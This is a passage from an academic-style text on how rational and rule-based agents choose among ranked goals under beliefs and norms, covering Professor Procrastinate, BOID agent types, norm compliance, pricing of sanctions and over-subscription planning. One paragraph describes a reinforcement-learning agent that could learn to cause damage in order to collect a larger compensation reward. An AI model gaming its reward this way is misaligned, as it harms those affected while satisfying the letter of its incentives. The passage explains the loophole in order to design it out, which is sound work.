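So far the obstacle has been John's absence, which Alice does not control. An obstacle can also be the agent's own future conduct, and philosophers have argued about such cases for decades. In 1986, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, even though he could. The worst outcome is that he accepts and no review appears. If he declines, a less qualified colleague will write an adequate one.

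Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, hold that whether he ought to accept depends on what he would actually do afterwards. Accepting would lead to the worst result, so on their view he ought to decline. They also hold that he ought to accept and write, because that is the best course open to him. Their view therefore implies that an agent can have a duty to do two things together without having a duty to do the first. Possibilists reply that what he ought to do depends on the best course he could follow. That course begins with accepting, so he ought to accept.

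Both answers are uncomfortable. Actualism seems to excuse the professor because of his own fault, and to require less of him the lazier he is. Possibilism gives him advice that everyone can foresee will leave the editor without a review.

A filter has to treat his case somehow, even if its designer has never thought about it. Let his list be

write the review ⊙ leave it to a colleague

and let him have a belief rule, based on his record, that he does not write reviews he has agreed to. If he would accept, he believes that he will not write this one, and if he would not accept, he will not write it either. Once his theory contains that belief, the 2016 filter moves to his colleague, just as it moves from John to Alice's parents. This agrees with the actualist.

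It does so because the filter checks for the belief "I will not write the review" and has no separate check for "I cannot write it". Governatori and colleagues do not seem to have intended this. They explain the rule about John's absence as giving Alice the belief that it is "not possible to visit him", but in the formula she believes only that she does not visit him. Cohen and Levesque's definition, as Meyer and colleagues present it, has the same mismatch. In words, an agent that intends an outcome believes it *can* achieve it by its own action, but the formula requires the agent to believe that it *will*.

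The result also depends on how the designer describes the options, because the filter checks only whether a listed item will happen, not what will follow from it. If the list had been "accept ⊙ decline", no belief would have counted against accepting. The professor would then have intended to accept, as the possibilist advises, but without intending to write.

A filter that moved to a fallback only when the agent believed he could not carry out an option would keep the review on the list, but it would raise a problem under Bratman's theory. Bratman holds that a rational agent's intentions should fit into one plan that could succeed if the agent's beliefs are true. The professor believes he will not write the review, and if he is right, no plan that includes writing it could succeed. Thomason goes further and holds that someone who comes to believe he will not act on a plan has already abandoned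 the intention. Possibilism may be right about what the professor ought to do, but on either view he cannot rationally intend to do it while he expects to fail.

Ignoring the difference altogether is dangerous, because predictions about oneself can be self-fulfilling. Suppose Alice has spent most recent Saturdays on the sofa and concludes that she will not visit her parents today. She moves on to the film, the next option on her list, and stays at home. Next Saturday she has more evidence that she never goes, even though she could have gone every time.

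The reverse mistake appears in a puzzle that the computer scientist Drew McDermott published in 1982. Dudley learns that Nell is tied to a railway track and decides to rescue her. He is confident in his plans, so he now believes that she will be rescued. He sees no point in working for something that will happen anyway, so he drops the intention, and the train hits Nell. Like Alice, who gives up because she predicts that she will fail, Dudley treats his own future actions as already settled.

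Thomason solves Dudley's problem with a conditional. Dudley may drop his intention as unnecessary only if Nell would be saved even if he acted on no plan to save her. It is not enough that she would be saved if he did not act on his present plan, because he might then reach her by another route. A similar conditional distinguishes the professor's obstacle from Alice's. The professor's review would appear if he acted on a plan to write it, so his obstacle is that he will not act. When John is abroad, acting on a plan to see him would not be enough for Alice, because she could go to his house and still not see him.

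A program could approximate this test. Thomason suggests that an agent store its reasons for beliefs about the future, so that it can check whether its belief that a goal will come about depends on its own intended actions. A belief filter could use the same records to check why the agent believes an item will fail. If the belief rests on facts outside the agent, the agent should move to the next item on the list. If it rests on a prediction that the agent will not try, the agent should first look for something it can do about that.

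Suppose a finished review is worth 10 to the professor, a colleague's review 5 and a broken promise 0. If he has a 0.1 chance of finishing, accepting is worth 1 and declining is worth 5, so he should decline. If weekly reminders from the editor would raise the chance to 0.6, accepting with reminders is worth 6, so he should accept and ask for them. Some philosophers defend this kind of middle position, in which an agent should follow the best course it can secure by what it decides now. A professor who has already tried reminders, deadlines and public promises without success should still decline, even though he could write the review.

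## Filtering by norms: what an agent does when a preferred outcome is forbidden

An agent's beliefs filter out outcomes that it expects not to get, but norms can also lead it to drop outcomes that it could still bring about. For example, the law forbids Alice to visit John while he is under home confinement, but she can still knock on his door, and he will probably open it. Whether she goes depends on how she ranks the law against her own wishes, and agents differ in that ranking.

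### Four components and a priority order

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) uses such differences to define types of agent. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each is a separate component made of if-then rules, and the intentions are decisions the agent made earlier. The paper considers an agent that faces more demands than it can meet, and whose main problem is choosing which desires and duties to follow.

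Broersen and colleagues list fifteen kinds of conflict, one for each way of choosing one or more of the four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. For example, a conflict between a duty to be honest and a duty to be polite involves only obligations. The agent settles conflicts between components by a fixed priority order, written as a string of their initials. There are 24 possible orders, but Broersen and colleagues keep only the six that begin with B, which they call realistic, because an agent that put its desires before its beliefs would be prone to wishful thinking. A realistic agent is social if its obligations come before its desires, and selfish if the order is reversed. It is stable if its earlier intentions come before both.

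The agent starts with a set of observations and adds conclusions to it. A rule applies if its condition is in the set and its conclusion does not contradict the set. The agent applies belief rules until none are left. It then applies one rule from the next component in its order and returns to the belief rules to work out the consequences. When no rule in any component applies, the set is complete and the agent passes it to a planner.

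One of their conflicts concerns someone who would like to smoke in his office, which is a non-smoking area. We can write it as three rules:

in office → non-smoking area (belief)

non-smoking area → no smoking (obligation)

in office → smoking (desire)

A social agent and a selfish agent both observe that they are in the office and conclude that it is a non-smoking area. The social agent applies the obligation rule first and adds "no smoking". The desire rule would contradict this, so it no longer applies, and the agent does not smoke. The selfish agent applies the desire rule first and adds "smoking", which blocks the obligation rule. It smokes, and its completed set does not record that it has violated a duty. With a ⊗ list, the duty would have remained in force after the violation.

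Earlier intentions complicate the labels. In another conflict, a man ought to see his mother-in-law this weekend but already plans to go to a conference. If he believes that each trip rules out the other, the six orders give these results:

| Order | Type | Smokes in the office | Spends the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOD | social, stable | no | at the conference |
| BOID | social | no | with his mother-in-law |
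| BODI | social | no | with his mother-in-law |
| BIDO | selfish, stable | yes | at the conference |
| BDIO | selfish | yes | at the conference |
| BDOI | selfish | yes | with his mother-in-law |

A social agent can therefore neglect a duty because of an old plan, while a selfish agent of the last type does its duty because it has no current desire to attend the conference.

Because the order applies to whole components, a social agent gives up even its strongest desire for the most trivial duty, and a selfish agent breaks even the most serious duty for its weakest desire. The agent also has no ranked fallback when a desire is overridden. The social smoker doesn't smoke, unless a separate rule gives him a desire to do something else. With an outcome list such as "smoke in the office ⊙ smoke outside", he would smoke outside.

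### Duties that depend on the decision

Broersen and colleagues take a harder example from Dignum and colleagues. Al has promised to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, but he cannot do both. If he is not going to do Bob's task, he ought to tell Bob. This duty does not exist until Al decides against Bob, but it may affect the decision. Bob's task may be trivial, but failing to warn him would give Al a reputation for being unreliable.

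Al therefore has to work out the consequences of each choice before he makes one. If the two promises have equal priority, the calculation branches and produces two complete sets:

- Al does Bob's task and does not do Chris's.
- Al does Chris's task, does not do Bob's, and tells Bob.

A separate component then selects one of the sets. If the planner can't find a feasible plan for that set, the component sends the next best one. Broersen and colleagues suggest several ways to choose, such as picking one at random or preferring the set that fulfils more desires, but they say all have drawbacks. They also mention attaching gains and losses to the rules, which they leave for later research.

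### What it costs to be a social agent

*BIO Logical Agents* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2007) rebuilt this kind of agent in defeasible logic, with rules for beliefs, intentions and obligations. *A Defeasible Logic for Modelling Policy-based Intentions and Motivational Attitudes* (Governatori, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2009) reported that an extended defeasible logic captures the basic aspect of BOID. "Social" has a stricter meaning for BIO agents, whose obligations must prevail over their intentions, so the man who goes to the conference is not social in this sense.

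Governatori and Rotolo found that social agents of this kind either need more complex computation or have philosophical drawbacks. A small example in Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2018), in *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*, helps to explain both problems. It uses only letters, but we can read it as a story about a trumpet player:

practise, at home ⇒ disturb neighbours

⇒O ¬disturb neighbours

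She intends to practise and intends to be at home. She believes she will be at home but has no belief yet about whether she will practise. The belief rule is stronger than the obligation rule.

Because she doesn't believe she will practise, she cannot conclude that she will disturb anyone. But belief rules convert into intention rules, so her two intentions together produce an intention to disturb the neighbours. According to Governatori and colleagues, the stronger belief rule also prevents the theory from deriving her duty not to disturb them. The philosophical drawback is that her intentions remove an obligation, even though the logic ranks obligations above intentions.

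To get the duty back, she has to give up some of her intentions. The "restoring sociality problem" is to decide whether an agent can do this without losing any of its other duties. Giving up every intention is not always a solution, because some duties depend on intentions. For instance, someone who intends to visit friends may have a duty to tell them so, and would lose that duty by cancelling the visit.

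Testing one selection of intentions is quick because the logic runs in linear time. But twenty intentions allow more than a million selections, and the problem is NP-complete, so avoiding the drawback requires the more complex computation. In *Norm Compliance of Rule-Based Cognitive Agents*, Rotolo also treats reconsidering intentions as a way to make an agent comply, and adapts belief-revision techniques to change the agent's rules.

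An agent may restore the duty and still not fulfil it. The trumpet player can restore hers by giving up either intention. If she stops intending to be at home but still believes she will be there, the belief rule no longer converts and her duty returns. But she can still practise at home as planned, so the neighbours hear the trumpet as much as before.

The 2016 logic handles the example better, but not completely. No mode prevails over obligations in that logic, so her intentions cannot remove the duty, and the duty keeps "disturb neighbours" from becoming a social intention. But if her outcome rules favour practising and being at home, both are social intentions, because no norm directly forbids either. An agent that acts on all its social intentions can therefore still break the law.

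### How duty lists and outcome lists differ

Governatori and colleagues gave duty lists and outcome lists the same form, but their 2016 logic uses different tests for moving to the next item. It moves down a duty list once the theory refutes the belief that the agent fulfils the current duty. For intentions, it moves down an outcome list only if the theory proves the opposite of the current item.

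The tests give different results when the theory supports neither a statement nor its opposite:

| What the theory proves about an item | Duty list | Outcome list, for intentions |
|---|---|---|
| It holds | stops | stops |
| Neither it nor its opposite holds | moves on | stops |
| Its opposite holds | moves on | moves on |

Suppose the only fact is that someone is driving, and the only rule is

drive ⇒O ¬damage ⊗ compensate

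No rule supports the belief that she causes no damage, so the theory refutes that belief and the next item on the list applies. She then has a duty to pay compensation, even though nobody has reported any damage. With Alice's list, by contrast, she still intends to visit John if she has no information about where he is.

The test for duties suits an inspector who expects people to prove they have complied, as with a tax return. It does not suit the driver, but a designer can fix this by adding a belief rule that people who drive normally cause no damage. The list then stops at the ban unless there is evidence of an accident.

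Duty lists and outcome lists also differ in what happens to an earlier item when the agent moves to the next one. The driver must compensate the victim only while the ban on damage is still in force, so after an accident she has both duties. Alice can intend to visit her parents only once she no longer intends to visit John, so one intention replaces the other. Her desire to see John corresponds to the driver's continuing duty, but it does not commit her to anything.

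Outcome lists therefore resemble contrary-to-duty obligations in their form, in which the order matters and repeated items are redundant, but not in how intentions change. Their intentions change more like duties in the logics that rank worlds, where a duty disappears once nobody can fulfil it. Alice's intention to visit John likewise disappears when she learns that he is away.

### Reaching an objective and complying with a norm

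Governatori and colleagues include a longer example about PeoplEyes, a firm that makes glasses. It shapes the lenses with an expensive laser and then mounts them on frames with one of two machines, preferably the newer one, which is faster and more precise. A new safety regulation forbids using the laser unless staff wear protective goggles. They write this as a duty list:

new regulation ⇒O ¬laser ⊗ goggles

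The firm's objective is to produce glasses. It must not use the laser, but if it does, it must provide goggles. The last row of the table adds a case missing from the example, where the firm complies by switching the laser off.

| Situation | Produces glasses | Complies with the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Laser in use, no goggles | yes | no |
| Laser in use, goggles worn | yes | yes, by compensating for a violation |
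| As above, but the newer mounting machine is broken | yes, with the older machine | yes, by compensating for a violation |
| Laser in use, no goggles, both mounting machines broken | no | no |
| Laser switched off | no | yes, without a violation |

Reaching an objective and complying are therefore independent, since all four combinations occur. A process can also comply as a whole while a duty is being violated. When staff wear the goggles, the process complies, but the duty not to use the laser remains in force and the firm is violating it. Governatori and colleagues consider it an important feature of their logic that it captures both facts.

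A designer has to add "¬laser" as a fact to represent that the laser is switched off. Deleting the rule that the firm uses the laser is not enough, because the theory would then support neither "laser" nor "¬laser". The duty list would move on to the next duty, and the firm would need goggles even though it never turns the laser on.

The social filter is stricter than the compliance test. Using the laser cannot be a social intention even when everyone wears goggles, because the duty not to use it still applies. If PeoplEyes acted only on social intentions and had no other way to shape lenses, it would have to stop production.

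That seems to be the wrong result for this regulation. A rule against using a laser without goggles is most naturally read as allowing the laser when people wear them, so a firm that provides goggles has nothing to compensate for. Prakken and Sergot made a similar point with cottages by the sea, where an owner may put up a fence without violating the ban on fences. The regulation could instead be

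new regulation, laser ⇒O goggles

Under this rule, using the laser can be a social intention for the firm, which must provide goggles whenever it uses the laser. The ⊗ list would suit a regulation that banned lasers outright but required firms that used them anyway to limit the danger.

The example has another weakness as a guide to action. In the version where the firm complies, Governatori and colleagues add the goggles as a fact but make the use of the laser depend on a duty to wear goggles. That duty applies whether or not anyone has bought goggles, so the theory still implies that the firm uses the laser even without the goggles among the facts. It would be safer to make the use of the laser depend on the goggles themselves.

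### Filtering or pricing

An agent could instead keep forbidden outcomes and subtract the expected cost of the sanction from their value. Suppose that, as before, visiting John is worth 10 to Alice and visiting her parents 7, and that the fine for an illegal visit costs her 20. If the chance of being caught is 0.1, the expected fine is 2, so visiting John is still worth 8 and she visits him. If the chance is 0.25, the expected fine is 5, so visiting John is worth only 5 and she visits her parents. With a social filter, she would visit her parents in both cases.

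Pricing has an advantage when the stakes are unusual. If John has collapsed and nobody else can reach him, visiting him is worth far more than the fine. The filter keeps her away unless a rule gives her a duty to help him that overrides the ban. Such rules work for emergencies that the designer foresaw, such as a nurse having to enter a quarantined house to treat a patient, but an agent that weighs penalties against benefits can also respond to unforeseen ones.

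However, the expected sanction is often smaller than the harm the norm is meant to prevent. Suppose an illegal visit does harm worth 8 to other people. Alice gains only 3 by choosing John over her parents, so the visit does more harm than good, but an expected fine of 2 does not deter her. With a 0.1 chance of being caught, the fine would have to be 80 for the expected fine to equal the harm, or 160 if the police halved their patrols. Under a filter, her conduct does not depend on how well the authorities set and enforce fines.

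An agent that prices violations also treats every ban as permission it can buy. This is reasonable for a parking rule if paying clears the violation, but not if the violation stays on the driver's record. An agent that considers only the amount due cannot tell these cases apart, so its designer has to mark which sanctions are charges and which are penalties for something the agent should not do at all.

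If the sanction is certain, an agent can price it without numbers by putting the whole package on its list:

visit parents ⊙ visit John and pay the fine ⊙ watch film

Here Alice would rather see her parents than pay the fine, and would rather pay the fine than stay at home. This ranking is easier to specify than a utility for every outcome, but it also exposes a gap in the social filter. If "visit John and pay the fine" is a single new item, no norm forbids it directly, even if a belief rule links it to visiting John. It therefore becomes Alice's social intention when her parents are away. The filter let the trumpet player practise at home for the same reason.

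Filtering gives no answer if a norm forbids everything on the list. Al will break one of his promises whatever he does, so he needs to compare the violations. An agent could reasonably combine the two methods by filtering out forbidden outcomes when a permitted one exists, and weighing the outcomes, with violations counted against them, when none does or when the norm only imposes a charge. The designer would still need a separate rule for emergencies like John's collapse, where a permitted option exists but is much worse than the forbidden one.

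### Choosing among whole plans

Testing the trumpet player's complete plan reveals the violation. If we add "practise" and "at home" to the facts, we can conclude from the belief rule that she disturbs the neighbours, which violates her duty. In general, a planner can add the actions of each candidate plan to the theory, compute what follows, and record which objectives the plan reaches, which duties it violates and which violations it compensates for. Governatori and colleagues describe a derivation as a virtual simulation of the activities involved. They also cite an earlier model of theirs that determines whether a business process complies with a set of norms and goals and, if not, where it fails.

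The planner then needs a rule for choosing among PeoplEyes's three candidate plans: switch off the laser, use it with goggles, or use it without them. Under the ⊗ version of the regulation, a planner that avoids violations before considering output would switch off the laser. A planner that allows violations as long as each one is compensated would use the laser with goggles. A planner that puts output first and uses compliance only to break ties would do the same, as long as goggles don't slow production. The choice in this case depends less on how much the firm cares about the law than on whether it counts a compensated violation as compliance.

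Like the social agent, this test requires a lot of computation. Twenty optional actions give more than a million combinations, before the planner considers their order. The planner can reduce the work by examining only plans that reach an objective, or by stopping at the first plan that complies, but then it may miss a better plan.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards by trial and error, avoids listing the plans in advance. The simplest way to teach such an agent a norm is to subtract a penalty for each violation, which is a form of pricing. Under a contrary-to-duty norm, such as one requiring compensation for damage, whether the agent should pay now depends on whether it caused damage earlier, so its description of its current situation must record outstanding violations.

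If the reward for compensating for damage is larger than the penalty for causing it, the agent can also learn to cause damage in order to compensate for it. For example, an agent that loses 3 points for causing damage and gains 5 for compensating comes out 2 points ahead each time it does both. Penalizing the agent for failing to compensate, instead of rewarding it for compensating, removes this incentive. Alternatively, a separate program can filter out forbidden actions before the agent chooses, but it still needs a ranking of violations for when every available action breaks a norm.

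## Choosing a set of objectives that can be achieved together

The belief filter and the norm filter test one outcome at a time, so they can pass objectives that an agent can achieve separately but not together. Suppose Alice has ten free hours this weekend. John is free only on Saturday and her parents only on Sunday, so she needs a separate trip for each, and she has two lists:

day with John (6 hours) ⊙ lunch with John (3 hours)

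day with parents (6 hours) ⊙ lunch with parents (3 hours)

No norm forbids any of these visits, and each fits into ten hours, so both day-long visits pass the filters. But together they take 12 hours. Alice can spend the day with one person and have lunch with the other, which takes 9 hours. Her lists don't determine which person she spends the day with.

A designer could try to solve this in the 2016 logic by adding two belief rules:

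day with John ⇒ ¬day with parents

day with parents ⇒ ¬day with John

Both rules convert to intentions, which creates a deadlock. To prove that Alice intends a day with John, we have to refute that she intends a day with her parents, and we can refute that only by proving that she intends a day with John. The theory leaves both intentions undecided, and Alice doesn't even intend a lunch.

Giving John priority only partly breaks the circle. Alice then intends to spend the day with John and not with her parents. But she must believe that she won't spend the day with her parents before she can reach lunch on their list, and intending to be with John does not produce that belief. The designer has to add the day with John to the facts and run the program again. The belief rule then applies, and Alice intends to have lunch with her parents.

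### What would decide between the mixed plans

A priority between the lists is the least that Alice could add. Weights would tell the program more. Suppose she values the visits like this:

| | Day | Lunch |
|---|---|---|
| John | 10 | 4 |
| Parents | 12 | 10 |

For Alice, a day with John and lunch with her parents is worth 20, while a day with her parents and lunch with John is worth 16. So she should spend the day with John, although a day with her parents is worth more to her. Cutting her parents' visit to lunch loses only 2, while cutting John's loses 6. If Alice had given priority to the people who matter most to her, she would have chosen the worse plan. Priority should go to the list where falling back to a lower option loses more value.

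If falling back to the second item is equally bad on both lists, she needs a rule for ties, such as giving the day to whoever she has seen less recently, or tossing a coin. Ordered disjunction's methods for comparing results across lists don't help, since either mixed plan achieves the first item on one list and the second item on the other.

### Planning with more goals than resources

NASA's space telescopes receive far more requests for observations than they have time for, and its Mars rovers can reach only a few of the rocks that geologists want to study. Smith (2004) points out in *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* that most planning programs took a fixed set of goals and reported failure unless they could achieve all of them. In an over-subscription problem, the program must also choose which goals to pursue.

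The usual method was greedy. The program considers the goals in descending order of importance, adds each one that still fits and discards the rest. With Alice's values, it adds the day with her parents, discards the day with John because only four hours remain, and adds lunch with John, which gives the plan worth 16. A program could do better by going through the lists one at a time and recording the best total value for each number of hours used. This always finds the best set if the total time is the sum of the hours each goal takes.

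The resources an objective requires can depend on which other objectives are chosen with it. In one of Smith's examples, a Mars rover has 8 units of energy. Driving to either of two rocks takes 4 units, driving between them takes 2, and photographing a rock takes 1. Estimated separately, each photograph requires 5 units, so the rover seems able to take only one. But it can drive to one rock, photograph it, then drive to the other and photograph that too, using 4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8 units.

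The time Alice needs for several objectives together may also differ from the sum of the times for each one. Suppose John lives near her parents, they are all free on Saturday, and two of the six hours for each day visit are travel. She can then see everyone on one trip, with two hours of travel and four hours at each house. That takes exactly ten hours, so she doesn't need a fallback. A program that added the times for separate visits would get twelve hours and exclude her best plan.

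Smith's solution uses the orienteering problem, in which a salesman with a fixed amount of fuel tries to collect as much prize money as possible from cities on a road map. His method has three steps:

1. Estimate what each experiment costs once the rover is at the right rock.
2. Draw a map in which the roads carry the driving costs and each experiment is a separate "city" next to its rock, with the experiment's scientific value as the prize.
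3. Solve the orienteering problem, and pass the chosen experiments to an ordinary planner in the order of the route.

Alice's two houses correspond to the rocks, her visits to the experiments, and her ten hours to the fuel. In the solution, she visits both houses on one trip.

The planner still has to check the result, because the map leaves out details such as whether two experiments share a step, like extending the rover's arm, or whether one needs sunlight at a particular hour. If an instrument takes a lot of energy to warm up, the program needs two copies of the map, one with the instrument on and one with it off, and each additional instrument like this doubles the number. In preliminary tests with 10 to 100 rocks, Smith's plans were typically worth 10% to 30% more than greedy ones. The advantage was greatest when the rocks worth visiting were far apart, and it disappeared when the rover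 had plenty of energy.

Finding the best possible set of objectives remains difficult. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (2026) tests a leading optimal over-subscription planner with budgets of 25%, 50% and 75% of an initial plan's cost. The main factors limiting how many problems it could solve were the length of the plans, the number of goals and how strongly the goals interacted.

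### Turning optional goals into costs

Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, show that ordinary planners can choose among optional goals without any new search method. They call an optional goal a soft goal and define the utility of a plan as

utility = total value of the soft goals achieved − cost of the actions

One method rewrites a problem with soft goals, which are optional, as one in which every goal is compulsory and the planner only has to find the plan with the lowest total cost. It replaces each soft goal with a compulsory goal that the planner can satisfy in two ways. If the plan has achieved the soft goal, the planner can "collect" it at no cost. If not, the planner can "forgo" it at a cost equal to its value. An "end" action stops all ordinary actions before any collecting or forgoing begins, so the planner cannot forgo a goal and then achieve it.

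To apply this to Alice, we split each list into steps. Seeing John for at least lunch is worth 4, and staying for the day is worth another 6. For her parents, the steps are worth 10 and 2. Alice has only ten hours, so the planner tracks how many are left and allows a visit only if enough remain. Using hours does not reduce a plan's total value.

| Plan | What Alice forgoes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Day with John, lunch with parents | the longer visit to her parents | 2 |
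| Day with parents, lunch with John | the longer visit to John | 6 |
| Lunch with each | both longer visits | 8 |
| No visits | everything | 22 |

The plan with the lowest cost has the highest utility. Keyder and Geffner prove that this holds in general, because the cost of a rewritten plan equals the total value of the soft goals minus the plan's utility. Here the total is 22, so a cost of 2 corresponds to a utility of 20.

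If both longer visits had been worth the same, the two mixed plans would have tied. The planner would have returned whichever it found first, so its search order would have acted as a tie-breaking rule even though nobody chose it for that purpose.

The result would also change if, instead of having a limited number of hours, Alice subtracted 1 from an objective's value for each hour it took. Three more hours with her parents would add 2 but subtract 3, so she would choose lunch with them even if she had the whole week free.

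Keyder and Geffner tested the method on 180 problems from the 2008 planning competition. The best planner designed for soft goals solved 71 of the original problems, while an ordinary planner solved 78 of the rewritten ones. They also compared programs that look for good plans without proving them optimal, and an ordinary planner found the best plan on almost 90% of 110 problems.

Later work follows the same approach. *Oversubscription Planning Complexity and Compilability* gives an efficient way to convert over-subscription problems into the ordinary problem of deciding whether a plan exists. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026) uses penalties to represent preferences about the order of software updates. If a plan applies two updates in the wrong order, the planner must incur a penalty before adding more steps.

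### Selecting goals by argument

All these calculations need numbers that a fallback list doesn't contain. Argumentation methods can work with the list's order alone. They build on a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, in which the only information about a set of arguments is which ones attack which others.

For Alice, each of the four visits gets an argument in its favour. A day and a lunch with the same person attack each other, since she wants only one of them. The two days attack each other because she hasn't time for both. Her lists rank each day above the corresponding lunch, so we delete the attacks by lunches on days. This leaves:

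- The day with John attacks lunch with John.
- The day with her parents attacks lunch with her parents.
- The two days attack each other.

A set of arguments is acceptable if none of its members attack one another and the set attacks every argument that attacks it. The day with John and lunch with her parents form an acceptable set, because only the day with her parents attacks either of them, and the day with John attacks it in return. The opposite mixed plan, the day with her parents and lunch with John, is acceptable for the same reason. The two lunches together are not, because the days attack them and neither lunch attacks the days. The largest acceptable sets are therefore the two mixed plans.

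A more cautious version accepts the arguments that nothing attacks, discards the arguments they attack, and repeats the process with those that remain. Every argument here has an attacker, so this version accepts nothing. If Alice gives priority to John, we delete the attack on the day with John by the day with her parents. The day with John then has no attacker, so we accept it and discard the day with her parents and lunch with John. This leaves lunch with her parents without an attacker, so we accept that too. The method produces the complete plan in one run, whereas the 2016 logic needed a new fact and a second run.

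However, attacks between pairs of arguments miss some conflicts. Suppose Alice has ten hours and three objectives that take four hours each. She can achieve any two, but all three would take twelve hours. No two objectives conflict, so there are no attacks, and the program accepts all three. To prevent this, a designer can let groups of arguments attack together or write arguments for whole plans, but the number of groups or plans can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

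### Planning with a partial ranking

Some planners rule out worse plans without ranking the two mixed ones. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2022) considers an agent that is unsure what its actions will lead to and can't compare every pair of outcomes. The paper ranks policies, which are rules for acting in each situation, by a "weak stochastic ordering". Roughly, one policy is at least as good as another if, for every possible outcome, it has at least as high a chance of leading to something at least as good as that outcome.

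Suppose one policy gives Alice a 0.8 chance of a day with John and lunch with her parents, and otherwise two lunches. A second policy has the same possible outcomes, but the chance of the better one is only 0.6. Alice should prefer the first policy to the second. But neither is comparable with a third policy that guarantees a day with her parents, so she needs some other way to choose between the first and the third.

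The objectives in this work concern what happens over time, such as making one event happen before another. *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (2025) represents them with a preference automaton, a machine whose states record the agent's progress. A preorder ranks these states. In Alice's case, a state would record which visits she has made, and the two states for the mixed plans would be unranked.

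*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) applies partial priorities to several moving agents. Each agent judges outcomes by several measures. Some measures take priority over others, and some pairs have no order. The paper also uses operations that make a preference more specific, such as placing one set of preferences below another. For example, placing Alice's list for her parents below her list for John selects the day with John. A designer can add such priorities where the agent needs a decision and leave other pairs unordered.

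### When the rest of the ideal is a bad fallback

Alice could change her plans for John without making lunch with her parents less pleasant. Other objectives depend on each other more closely. Suppose she has a heart condition, and her doctor prescribes one drug for her heart and another to protect her stomach from the heart drug. The stomach drug has its own side effects.

| What she takes | Value |
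|---|---|
| Both drugs | 10 |
| Heart drug only | 6 |
| Neither | 4 |
| Stomach drug only | 0 |

If the pharmacy runs out of the heart drug, she should take neither. But if each drug has its own list, only the heart drug's list changes, so she still intends to take the stomach drug and ends up with the worst result in the table. Her plan still resembles the ideal more closely than taking nothing would, since it keeps one of the two drugs.

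Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, discuss a similar example of two pills, adapted from the philosopher David Estlund. They contrast it with an example in which a patient needs a rub for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes. If the pharmacy has no drops, the patient should still use the rub, because each remedy helps without the other.

A threshold can have the same effect as an interaction. In another of their examples, an adviser recommends paying an extra $1,000 into a retirement fund because the government will match it, but the saver has only $900. If the government matches every dollar up to $1,000, she does best to pay in the $900. If it instead makes a single payment of $1,000 to people who contribute at least that much, she gets nothing from the government and would do better to keep her money. The fallback "$1,000 ⊙ $900" therefore suits only the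 dollar-for-dollar policy.

### What the theorem of the second best covers

Philosophers often link such cases to a theorem that the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. The Blog of the APA's *Affirmative Action and the General Theory of the Second Best* (2023) describes the reasoning at issue. A philosopher imagines a perfectly just society, in which race has no bearing on university admissions, and concludes that our society should remove it from admissions too. Economists had similarly reasoned that because perfectly competitive markets are efficient under strict conditions, real markets should be made as competitive as possible.

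The theorem concerns quantities that can vary continuously. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, sets out its mathematical model. An agent chooses values for x₁, …, xₙ to maximize F(x₁, …, xₙ), subject to a constraint G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 that forces it to trade some quantities against others. At an ordinary maximum, every pair of quantities satisfies

Fᵢ / Fⱼ = Gᵢ / Gⱼ

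Here Fᵢ is the rate at which value rises with xᵢ, and Gᵢ is the rate at which xᵢ uses up what the constraint allows. If the two ratios differed, the agent could gain by trading a little of one quantity for the other. If something prevents the agent from satisfying this equation for one pair, the theorem implies that the best remaining choice need not satisfy it for the other pairs either.

Lipsey and Lancaster made a stronger claim, that the agent would in general have to depart from all the other conditions. Schwarz's *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* also gives a strong reading, on which all the ideal exchange rates change unless both the value function and the constraint are separable. Hammerton and Patra insist on the weaker claim that the other conditions may fail. Even the weaker claim shows that an agent can't assume the rest of its ideal still applies.

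A function is separable if it is a sum of parts that each depend on one quantity. Suppose Alice divides twelve hours among cooking, reading, walking and painting, and the value of each is the natural logarithm of the hours she spends on it, so each extra hour adds less. Ideally, she spends three hours on each. If she must spend twice as long cooking as reading, her best plan is four hours of cooking, two of reading, and still three each of walking and painting. The value and the constraint are both separable, so this requirement does not change the time she spends on the other two activities.

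The two drugs are different because their effects interact. If we let a and b be the fractions of a full dose of the heart drug and the stomach drug, one formula that gives all four values in the table is

value = 10 − 6(1 − a)² − 4(b − a)²

If the pharmacy has only half a dose of the heart drug, a full dose of the stomach drug gives 7.5, and half a dose gives 8.5. So the best dose of one drug depends on how much of the other is available. Schwarz thinks the theorem's proof requires competition for a limited resource, and the drugs don't compete for one, so this isn't strictly an instance of the theorem. The original choice between taking and not taking each drug fits the theorem even less, because it has no continuous quantities.

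Hammerton and Patra make the same objection to a popular illustration by the philosopher Robert Goodin. Someone whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls may prefer a year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, although the Ford has two of the three ideal features. The example is convincing, but colour can't be a variable in a differentiable function, so Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem doesn't apply to it. The drug and car examples both refute the general rule of keeping as much of the ideal as possible, but neither relies on the theorem.

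The theorem also does not show that staying close to an ideal is usually wrong. Schwarz argues that the best available outcome is plausibly also the closest to the ideal if we describe outcomes by features that are valuable in themselves, the values of those features add up, and more of each is always better. Alice's lists for John and her parents roughly fit this description, but the stomach drug does not, because she values it only as a means of tolerating the heart drug.

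In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, Lipsey (2007) criticised both attempts to restore the ideal rules and general rules for improving an economy piece by piece. Similarly, a designer of fallback lists has to find out which objectives interact.

### Repairing the list with a conditional rule

Alice's faulty theory has two outcome rules:

heart condition ⇒U heart drug

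heart condition ⇒U stomach drug

The obvious repair is to make the stomach drug depend on an intention to take the heart drug:

I heart drug ⇒U stomach drug

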